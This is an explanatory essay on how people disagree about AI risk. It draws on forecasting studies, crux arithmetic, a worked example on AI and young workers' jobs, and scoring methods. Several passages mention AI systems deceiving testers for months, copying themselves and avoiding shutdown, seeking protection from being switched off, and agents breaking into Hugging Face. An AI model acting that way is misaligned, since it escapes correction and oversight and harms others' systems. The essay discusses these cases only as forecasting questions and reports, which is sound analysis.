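The people in most of those experiments read about AI for only a few minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, has twice had people who disagree about AI debate it for much longer. They gave their reasons and read each other's replies, but hardly changed their minds.

### The 2022 tournament

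In the Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments) estimated how likely AI and other threats were to destroy humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

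In theory, perfectly rational people with the same prior beliefs cannot disagree if they all know each other's conclusions and know that the others are rational. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites Robert Aumann's proof of this, but adds that identical priors are a doubtful assumption in practice. People who start with very different priors can hear all of each other's reasons and still disagree.

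Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had not spent enough time on the arguments, or that the experts were not the right people to present them. The Institute designed a second study partly to test these explanations.

### Eight weeks of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree about a question design and carry out a study of it together. The Institute's staff designed most of this one, which ran in April and May 2023, but the participants proposed many of the questions. Eleven participants were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two specialists) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and others who knew a lot about AI, and the staff expected them to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%. The two groups debated on an online forum, and every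 two weeks each sceptic had a video call with someone from the concerned group, in which they summarised each other's views.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full results. They also published an article on the study in *Risk Analysis*, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

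| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 31 | 80 |
| Median estimate at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median estimate at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The most optimistic member of the concerned group ended up more worried than the most pessimistic sceptic. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously. GPT-4 had just come out, so some of the small convergence came from the news rather than the discussion.

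The strict definition of catastrophe does not explain the gap. Sceptics often argued that killing everyone would be very hard, but the groups also disagreed about whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median estimate of that probability was 32%, and the sceptics' was 1%.

Experts on other subjects can be stubborn too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when researchers who had taken part in such projects were asked whether they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Some of these researchers had run new studies together, whereas the Institute's participants could only exchange arguments about events decades away.

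### Did they understand each other?

After the project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked all participants for the best arguments on each side. The concerned and sceptical groups each described the other's case much as the other group did. Both wrote, for example, that extinction would require many things to go wrong (a sceptical argument) and that nobody yet knows how to align a powerful system (an argument for concern).

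This is fairly good evidence that they were not just misunderstanding each other. But the researchers judged the resemblance themselves, and someone can list an argument without understanding why others find it convincing. The two groups also prepared unequally. The sceptics had to read a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk, while the concerned group spent less than half as much time on the project.

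A 2025 survey of 111 AI experts by Severin Field suggests that experts may not all know the same arguments. Their views fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as resources and protection from being switched off. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

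But familiarity can't explain much of the disagreement. The correlation between knowing a technical term and taking the risks seriously would account for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Several of the Institute's sceptics discussed instrumental convergence at length and remained unconvinced, saying that theoretical arguments showed it was possible, but not that it was likely.

### How to value a crux

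The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger dispute. A good crux could plausibly be answered either way, and the answer has to matter.

Suppose Maria thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. She also thinks there is a 30% chance that by 2030 an AI system will deceive its testers for months, and she would then raise her estimate to 25%. Her estimate today should be the average of the two estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is:

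10% = 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × (her estimate if it does not happen)

The first part comes to 7.5%. Dividing the remaining 2.5% by 0.7 gives about 3.6%. Maria contradicts herself if she says she would stay at 10% when no such deception occurred, because she plans to count the bad news and ignore the good.

The crux would move Maria up by 15 percentage points with probability 0.3 and down by about 6.4 points with probability 0.7, so on average it would move her by 9 points. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic version of this average, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. If *p* is the old estimate and *q* the new one, the size of a change is

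*q* × log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

With natural logarithms, Maria's move to 25% scores 0.092 and her move to 3.6% scores 0.030. The value of the crux is 0.3 × 0.092 + 0.7 × 0.030, or about 0.049. No question could be worth more to her than asking an infallible oracle about the catastrophe itself, which is worth 0.325 on the same scale, so her crux is worth about 15% of the maximum.

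Few of the study's questions did as well. Each person's own best question had a median value of 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. People who are nearly certain also have little room to change their minds. Someone who gives an event a 0.1% probability cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

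### Which events would change their minds?

The participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones. The table gives the median answers for six events that might happen by 2030. For comparison, the medians at the start of the study were 25% and 0.10%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Risk if it happens (concerned) | Risk if it happens (sceptics) |
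|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1.0% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1.0% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters expect technology that could cause extinction by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0.75% |
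| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.10% |

The first question did the most to bring the two sides together, though not by much. It is whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will find all three abilities. The typical pair on this question were a sceptic the researchers call Blake, at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, at 22.9%. Yael would go up to 30.5% if METR found the abilities and down to 19.4% if it did not, while Blake would barely move, so the gap between them would grow to about 30 points or shrink to about 19.

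Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance and Blake 15%. Rosenberg and colleagues used a compromise of about 22%, which makes the expected gap about one percentage point smaller than it is now, or about 5% smaller on their logarithmic scale. But Yael's own forecast implies no change in her estimate on average, as any consistent forecaster's must. Nearly all of the expected narrowing comes from assuming that she overestimates the chance of the finding.

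Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. News that alignment researchers had become less worried would make the concerned group much less worried too, but would not change the median sceptic's view. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence, rather than simply copy their peers. Even so, people who trust different people can respond differently to the same news, as Carla and David did.

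Some popular subjects of debate were poor cruxes. Faster American growth, compulsory testing of AI systems and greater partisanship made no difference to the median person in either group. The two groups disagreed about whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, with median probabilities of 43% and 2%. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight less likely, and four thought it would make no difference.

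All these numbers are shaky, because people find it hard to predict what they would believe in hypothetical situations. When the concerned participants had about ten minutes to consider two AI disasters, the second larger than the first, their median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe if both happened was 37%. When they had about an hour, it was 17%, lower than their initial estimate.

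### Agreement over a thousand years

The two sides came closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a group of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. These are the median estimates.

| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
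| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The groups also agreed that AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (they put the chances at 88% and 90%), but they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected the last few tasks to take a long time to automate, as they have with self-driving cars, and robots to lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop such powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

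The agreement is weaker than the totals suggest. At least three-quarters of the concerned group were more pessimistic about the next thousand years than the median sceptic. Nobody has a track record of forecasting a millennium ahead. Still, the agreement shows that these sceptics did not think AI was safe. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### Who has to prove what?

The sceptics and the concerned group both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years will die out within decades. The concerned group thought it more extraordinary to claim that humans will go on living safely beside something more intelligent, since many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

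One participant called these ways of thinking "default-success", in which several things have to go wrong before humanity dies out, and "default-failure", in which several things have to go right for it to survive. If there are five such steps, each with a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of catastrophe is about 3% on the first view and 97% on the second. The figures differ because the first view assumes that humanity survives if any step doesn't happen, while the second assumes that it dies out.

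CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* uses a die to help explain why people put the burden of proof in different places. The die has a star on one side and possibly on three others. A person asked how confident they are of rolling a star might reasonably say one in six, because only one side definitely has one. If asked whether a star could come up, they might say four in six. Someone who thinks critics must prove that AI is dangerous will naturally focus on the first number, while someone who thinks companies must prove that it is safe will focus on the second.

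They could therefore disagree about policy even if they agreed about everything known and unknown. This can't fully explain the Institute's results, because every participant had to answer the same question with a single probability.

### What has happened since

Some forecasts from the 2022 tournament have already proved too cautious. The experts expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* says a September 2025 follow-up found that both groups had badly underestimated progress. It also reports, second-hand, that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that then occurred.

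Most of the questions from the 2023 study run until 2030, and what would settle them is not always clear. One was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it had, for instance, carried out a cyberattack on its own initiative. The sceptics gave this a 5% chance and the concerned group 30%. OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but a pause arguably does not count as disabling a system if training later resumes. The break-in does not settle the METR question either, because an evaluator would have to find all three abilities.

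Early results can also make the side that expects more to happen look more accurate than it is, because "yes" forecasts can be confirmed before the deadline and "no" forecasts can't. A fair comparison won't be possible until 2030.

The mistakes about mathematics and benchmarks are evidence against the sceptics' habit of assuming that change is usually slow. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The sceptics already expected very capable AI this century, but doubted that it would want to kill everyone or be able to. To raise their estimate of the risk from 0.12% to 20%, they would need evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Medals in mathematics are hardly such strong evidence, because they would also be likely if people keep control of AI. The experts, who were more worried than the sceptics, underestimated progress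 too.

### Who joins each side?

People with different views of AI also end up in different jobs. Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments about AI risk and 100 find them convincing. Half of those 100 go to work in AI safety, and so do 2% of the other 900. The field now has 68 people, and 50 of them (74%) believe in the danger, although the arguments convinced only 10% of the people who studied them. The worried researchers may still be right, since most people who study earthquakes probably also think earthquakes are dangerous. But the share of safety researchers who are worried is a poor measure of how convincing the arguments are.

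The sceptics in the Institute's study had been selected differently. Superforecasters earn that name mostly by forecasting world events over the next two years or less. In one large project, the average question was open for 214 days. Someone who assumes that little will change in seven months will usually do well, but nobody knows whether the same assumption works over 77 years. Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed that the sceptics met deadlines more often and spent longer on each question, and wondered whether personality played a part.

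Funding connects many of the people who worry about AI. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the 2023 study, and its staff suggested some of the concerned participants and much of the sceptics' reading. Under the study's rules, Open Philanthropy researchers would also decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe. There is no sign that this biased the results, and the study did little to change the sceptics' minds. But a researcher whose salary and friends come from the same small community has a lot to lose by deciding that the danger is exaggerated.

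People in a small community also tend to defer to the same few thinkers, which makes their opinions less independent. If the errors of 100 researchers have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, their average estimate is only about as accurate as that of five independent researchers (100 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 4.8). Adding another thousand like them would hardly improve the average. In an information cascade, where people follow earlier opinions instead of their own evidence, even a large group's opinion may be no better informed than that of its first few members.

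The same problems affect people who work at AI companies, who often own shares and have colleagues as friends. People who think the work is reckless are less likely to join and more likely to leave, so those who remain tend to believe that someone can build the technology safely. Employees have incentives to be reassuring, but they may also gain if investors believe the company's systems are powerful enough to be dangerous.

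Critics of AI risk have reputations to protect too. Someone who has spent years calling the danger hype would be embarrassed to announce a change of mind, and might lose readers or speaking invitations. Critics who become convinced that AI could kill everyone are no longer counted as critics, so the group looks more unanimous than it otherwise would. Critics may also cite the same few books and essays. If so, agreement among fifty of them is no stronger evidence than agreement among fifty safety researchers.

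## How can one person judge an AI story without joining a camp?

Counting the experts on each side of an AI story is a poor way to judge whether it is true when people choose their field partly by what they already believe. A person can instead break the story into claims, estimate how likely each one is, and later check those estimates against events. Six steps can help with this. Psychologists have tested some of them separately, but not the whole sequence.

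"AI is already taking entry-level jobs" is a good story to practise on, because good researchers disagree about it and new data arrive every month. Suppose Joan advises university students on careers. Many of her students probably believe the story. In a survey reported in KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field.

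### Split the story into claims

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. The paper sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three.

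So for every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 at the end. If those occupations had kept pace with the rest, there would have been 110. The missing 21 are 19% of 110, which is the gap that newspapers report. Employers created the gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

"AI is already taking entry-level jobs" combines at least four claims about this:

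- Young workers have fallen behind in occupations that AI could do.
- AI caused much of the gap.
- More young people are out of work as a result.
- Workers of all ages are losing jobs to AI.

The first claim has fairly good support. Using separate government records, Tucker (2026) found in *You're (not) Hired* that employment of workers in their early twenties fell by 12% in the most exposed industries and states over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that Germany's ifo Institute found a 14% fall in full-time work among people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations, but that Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on the young across the EU. The size of the American effect is also uncertain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap between the most and least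 exposed groups between 2022 and 2024 was about 13 percentage points in the payroll records but only about 2 in a large national survey.

The evidence so far goes against the third claim. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied Americans aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree in the summer of 2026. Unemployment in this group did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking.

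People cite Fairlie and Wu against Brynjolfsson and colleagues, but both can be right. A graduate who would have become a programmer may take a hospital job instead, which reduces employment in occupations exposed to AI without adding to unemployment. In the payroll data, total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only about 2%.

The fourth claim looks false for now. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

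Headlines often merge the first two claims. Mousicos (2025) covered an earlier version of the payroll study under the title *AI Has Caused Entry-Level Employment to Drop, Says Study*, but the researchers do not claim to have shown that AI was the cause. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, as an example from the University of Warwick will show.

Joan concentrates on the second claim. "Much of the gap" is too vague to estimate, so she asks whether AI had reduced the employment of young workers in exposed American occupations by at least 10% by June 2026, compared with a world without it. A 10% reduction would be about half of the gap. Brynjolfsson told KERA News that AI is "not the whole story, but it's part of the story", and he could be right whether the answer to Joan's question is yes or no, so the threshold matters a great deal.

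### Start from more than one comparison class

Joan then needs to make a starting estimate, as far as possible without using the new studies. The estimate will depend on which past cases she compares AI with.

Joan could compare AI with earlier technologies that spread through the whole economy. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution compared how quickly the mix of American occupations changed after computers, the internet and ChatGPT arrived. According to Money's *Don't Blame AI for the Crummy Job Market* (2025), the pace in the first 33 months after ChatGPT was not much different from the pace in the other periods. If AI is like these technologies, a 10% effect on any large group within four years would be unusual, and Joan might give it a 10% chance.

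Joan could also compare language models with machines that did the main task of one job. Telephone operator was once among the most common jobs for young American women. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that mechanical switching eliminated most of these jobs between 1920 and 1940, although later generations of young women found other work. If language models can do the main task of a junior programmer, as mechanical switches did for operators, a large effect is much more plausible, and Joan might give it a 40% chance.

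Both numbers depend on Joan's judgment of how closely each historical comparison fits, and someone else could reasonably choose 5% and 50%. But writing down both keeps her from treating the first comparison that came to mind as the only one. She keeps the whole range, from 10% to 40%, because an average of 25% would hide how much her estimate depends on which comparison she uses.

### Ask how likely the evidence would be if the story were false

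Evidence that fits a story may fit its rivals just as well. To find out whether it does, Joan needs to imagine in some detail a world where AI has had little effect on junior jobs, and ask whether researchers would still have found a gap.

Employers might have hired fewer beginners even without AI, because the occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. Remote work gives employers a separate reason to avoid beginners, who are harder to supervise and slower to learn at a distance. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) report a rank correlation of 0.77 between exposure to AI and exposure to remote work, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. They examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they considered each exposure separately, a difference of two standard deviations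 between occupations predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they put both into the same statistical model, the effect of remote work remained and most of the AI effect disappeared.

The timing also fits the AI story poorly. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, on the blog Forked Lightning, the economist David Deming notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) describes research by Joshua Mask, who found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm among those in occupations exposed to AI.

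Other details are harder to explain without AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues also accounted for remote work, their gap shrank only slightly. They found a gap even in jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Young workers lost the most ground where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data, AI still predicted a decline, so the two teams may disagree mainly because their data differ.

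But the gap halved when Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for how many people in each occupation had degrees. This is hard to interpret, because something else may have hurt graduate jobs, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university.

Joan can now estimate a likelihood ratio for each main finding.

| Finding | If the claim is true | If it is false | Ratio |
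|---|---|---|---|
| A gap among young workers only, largest where AI replaces tasks | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| The AI effect mostly disappears beside remote work in Lambert and Schindler's data | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |
| No jump in graduate unemployment in summer 2026 | 60% | 80% | 0.75 |

The ratios multiply to 1.125, which raises Joan's 10% to about 11% and her 40% to about 43%. After several evenings of reading, her estimates have barely changed. Each study would have moved them by itself, but the studies point in opposite directions.

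The percentages in the table are again her own judgements. Ratios of 5, 0.7 and 0.9 are also defensible, and they would change her range to 26% to 68%. If small changes like these decide the answer, she should not be confident in it.

She leaves Tucker's study and the German figures out of the calculation. They strengthen the claim that the gap exists, but remote work could have produced similar gaps in those data too, so they do little to show whether AI caused it.

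A new study should usually adjust an estimate without replacing it. After the first version of the payroll study, the journalist Derek Thompson wrote in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People Just Got Stronger* that he was considering changing his mind for the second time in a few months. He deserves credit for saying so publicly. But someone who keeps a running estimate can go from 30% to 45% and back without having to announce each time that they have switched sides.

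### Ask whether you would accept it from the other side

Joan may have judged the studies she liked less strictly. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a simple remedy for this bias. They gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. In earlier research, students had rated the study that agreed with them as better designed, and said afterwards that they held their original view more strongly.

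This time the psychologists told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, which made no difference. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. These students no longer favoured the study that supported their own side, and their views did not become more extreme.

Joan can do the same with the payroll study. Suppose it had found that young workers in exposed occupations were 19% ahead. Someone who fears for junior jobs would probably point out that the records come from one payroll company's clients, that accounting for education halves the result, and that a national survey finds a much smaller gap. The same objections apply equally to the real result.

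A sceptic can imagine that Fairlie and Wu had found a jump in unemployment. He might object that one summer is too short a period to judge by, and that a survey of recent graduates is too small to measure their unemployment precisely. If so, he should admit that such a survey could also have missed a modest rise.

The test is about methods, so Joan does not have to find both results equally believable. She may still think a surprising result needs more support than an expected one, as long as she finds the same flaws in the methods behind both.

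Experiments with a clear comparison provide reasonably good evidence for considering the opposite, and similar instructions reduce other errors, such as overconfidence. But most of the experiments are short and involve students who have just been told what to do. They do not show that people remember to consider the opposite without being told, or that it improves their judgement of AI. It can also backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found in 2002 that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that its outcome had been predictable, probably because ten were hard to think of. Thinking of two good objections may therefore work better than trying to make a long list.

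### Name a number and a date

A story can't be corrected if no event could count against it. In Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again*, the economist Noah Smith complains that if AI never takes many jobs, some people will keep saying that it is about to, and can always find some group of workers who are doing badly. A sceptic can likewise attribute every bad jobs figure to interest rates, remote work or the pandemic.

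Joan can avoid both by writing down in advance what she will check. The Stanford team updates its figures every month. On a consistent measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. If AI is a major cause and keeps improving, the gap should continue to grow. If employers were mainly adjusting to remote work, it should level off at some point. So Joan asks whether the gap will be at least 22% in the data for June 2027. She thinks the chance is 70% if her claim about AI is true and 40% if it is false.

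Suppose that by now she gives the claim a 30% chance, which is within her range. Her forecast that the gap will reach 22% is then 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 49%. If it does, her estimate for the claim should rise to 0.21 / 0.49, or about 43%. If it does not, her estimate should fall to 0.09 / 0.51, or about 18%. The question is therefore a modest crux for her, because the answer will shift her view without settling it.

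She has to specify the measure as well as the date. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a different headline measure in earlier versions of the study, which gave 13% and then 16%. The 19% figure therefore can't be added to those two to show steady growth.

A second question covers the claim about unemployment. Since 2022, average summer unemployment among recent graduates has been between 6.3% and 7.8%, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect on hiring*. Joan gives an 80% chance that this average will be no higher than 7.8% in the summer of 2027.

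### Keep score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how far a forecast was from what happened, so lower scores are better. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
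| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

If graduate unemployment stays at or below 7.8%, Joan will score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it goes higher, she will score (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, so anyone can get that score without knowing anything about unemployment.

Because the errors are squared, people can expect the lowest, and so best, score by forecasting what they really believe. Suppose Joan believes an event has a 70% chance. If she forecasts 70%, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% or retreating to 50% would raise this to 0.25, and forecasting 100% would raise it to 0.30.

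Joan can learn very little from one score, because an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five. Over many forecasts, a person who says 80% and is right 80% of the time will average 0.16. Someone who is right equally often but always says 95% will average about 0.18. Joan would need dozens of forecasts to notice such a small difference, so she should add easier questions, such as whether a particular company will announce layoffs by March.

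Joan also cannot score her claim about the cause of the gap, because nobody will ever observe the world without AI. She can only score the predictions that follow from the claim. The same is true of many larger disputes about AI.

### Training, imitation and identity

Forecasting training has the best evidence of any technique here. Between 2011 and 2015, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events in a tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. They randomly assigned some volunteers to a probability course that took less than an hour. It taught several methods, including looking for similar past cases, averaging several estimates and watching for common biases. In each of the four years, those who took the course had Brier scores (a measure of forecast accuracy) 6% to 11% better than those who did not.

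This is a real but modest improvement, equivalent to an average falling from 0.20 to about 0.18. The volunteers also got regular feedback on questions that mostly closed within a year. Because they took the course as a whole, the experiment cannot show which parts helped. Good forecasters can still be wrong about AI, as the superforecasters were about its progress in mathematics.

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in 2011. A person writes a defence of a view they reject, and people who hold the view try to pick it out from essays by real believers. The writer passes if these readers do no better than guessing. Joan could write one paragraph as someone convinced that AI is destroying junior jobs and another as someone who blames remote work, then show each to a colleague who holds that view.

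The test helps catch misunderstandings, because a person who can't state an argument in a form its supporters recognise has probably not judged it yet. There is little evidence that the test makes people more accurate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, sceptics and concerned participants could describe each other's case well, but their estimates hardly moved. Someone might also pass the test by copying the other side's vocabulary.

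The popular advice to hold fewer identities has the weakest evidence. In his 2009 essay *Keep Your Identity Small*, the programmer and investor Paul Graham argued that people cannot think clearly about anything that has become part of their identity, so they should let as few labels as possible into it. Julia Galef is less strict in *The Scout Mindset* (2021), where she says people can keep their labels if they treat them as descriptions of what they currently believe rather than as something to defend.

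Graham and Galef's advice fits Cohen's finding that students followed their party on welfare without noticing. But they argue mostly from experience and examples, and it would be hard to test in an experiment whether people judge evidence better after giving up an identity. People who scored high on open-mindedness questionnaires did slightly better in the forecasting tournament, but that may only mean that good thinkers describe themselves accurately. Giving up a label can also make a person lose friends or work, while considering the opposite takes a few minutes.

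### Mistakes that look like fairness

People who try to stay out of camps also make mistakes, such as false balance, which means giving two sides equal weight when the evidence is unequal. For example, the claim that AI has already caused job losses across the whole American economy has little support, even from the researchers who found the gap among young workers. An article that quoted one expert for it and one against would wrongly suggest a close dispute.

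Knowing how many experts take each side may not keep readers from misjudging how much the experts agree. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many experts took each side of various questions. Some people also read a comment from one expert on each side. Where nearly all the experts agreed, people who had read the two comments thought there was less agreement than people who had seen only the count did.

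Another mistake is to treat the midpoint between the camps as neutral. If one camp says 0% and another says 40%, the midpoint is 20%. If a third person then says 90%, the midpoint jumps to 45%, although nobody has learned anything about AI. The middle also depends on how it is calculated. At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the concerned group's median risk of catastrophe was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The ordinary average of these is about 10%, but the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.5%. Someone who picks either figure is making a substantial claim and needs reasons for it as much as the camps do.

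In the jobs dispute, neither team of researchers found that the gap was half due to AI and half due to remote work, though that answer sounds moderate. The two explanations may also overlap. Deming's title suggests that remote work paved the way for AI, since a task that people can hand to someone they never meet may be easier to hand to a machine. If he is right, there may be no clear way to divide the gap between the two.

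People can also become attached to being seen as independent. A commentator known for independence may gain readers by criticising both sides and lose them by admitting that one side is right, which gives him the same kind of incentive as a loyal member of a camp. One warning sign is that he defends AI among its critics and attacks it among its fans. Another is that he can't name an important question on which he fully agrees with a camp.

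Correcting one side's story can go too far. The University of Warwick announced Lambert and Schindler's paper under the title *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*. But Lambert and Schindler do not rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market, and their data stop in 2025. A reader who was pleased to drop the story about AI could easily adopt one about remote work that is no better supported.

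### When to agree with a camp

Joan should adopt a camp's conclusion when her own estimate supports it. If the gap keeps growing, spreads to jobs that nobody does from home and starts to appear in graduate unemployment, she should say that AI is taking entry-level jobs, even if people she dislikes have been saying so for years. If she rejected the conclusion because of who holds it, her belief would depend on the camp as much as if she had accepted it for that reason.

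A person can accept one of a camp's claims without accepting the others, such as the claims that AI will soon replace everyone or that governments should tax it.

Joan can't spend several evenings on every question, so she will have to trust somebody on most of them. She can reasonably adopt a group's view without checking it when its members have a good record on similar questions, reached their conclusions separately, and would have said so if the evidence had pointed the other way.

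Joan can also sometimes act before she knows who is right. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine that they needed more staff. On a five-point scale, managers who pictured complex work requiring judgement and knowledge of the context were 0.54 points less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner than those who pictured standardised tasks. Managers may act differently from how they answer a survey, but Joan can still suggest that students look for jobs that involve judgement, in case AI is the problem, and for offices where experienced colleagues are present, in case remote work is. Students would lose little by following either suggestion if it turned out to be unnecessary, so a 10% chance of a large AI effect may be enough to justify the first.

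## How can people who disagree about AI reason and act together?

Joan, the careers adviser, could adjust her estimates alone, but a parliament voting on an AI law, or a company deciding whether to release a new system, has to choose one course of action for people who disagree. Those people can try to find out exactly where they disagree, which sometimes brings them closer. Even if it doesn't, they may still find a plan that suits both sides.

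### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a technique called double crux. Two people who disagree about a question look for another disagreement that, if resolved, could change either person's mind about the question.

Sabien's *Double Crux* sets out five steps. Suppose Anna fears that AI will escape human control and wants a law that makes AI companies hire outside testers before they release a system. Ben thinks this danger is tiny and opposes the law.

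1. They identify the disagreement, which is about the law and not about AI in general.
2. They make it specific. They agree to discuss only the five largest companies.
3. They look for cruxes and compare them. Anna thinks outside testers find serious faults that companies miss, and Ben thinks they hardly ever do.
4. Each imagines being wrong about the testers, to check that this really would change their mind about the law.
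5. They repeat the process until they reach something they can look up, such as how many serious faults outside testers found in the last 20 systems they examined.

Sabien counts it as a success if Anna and Ben agree on the if-then statements: the law is worth having if outside testers find many faults that companies missed, and not worth having if they don't. Anna and Ben may still disagree about what the testers will find, but they now know what evidence to look for.

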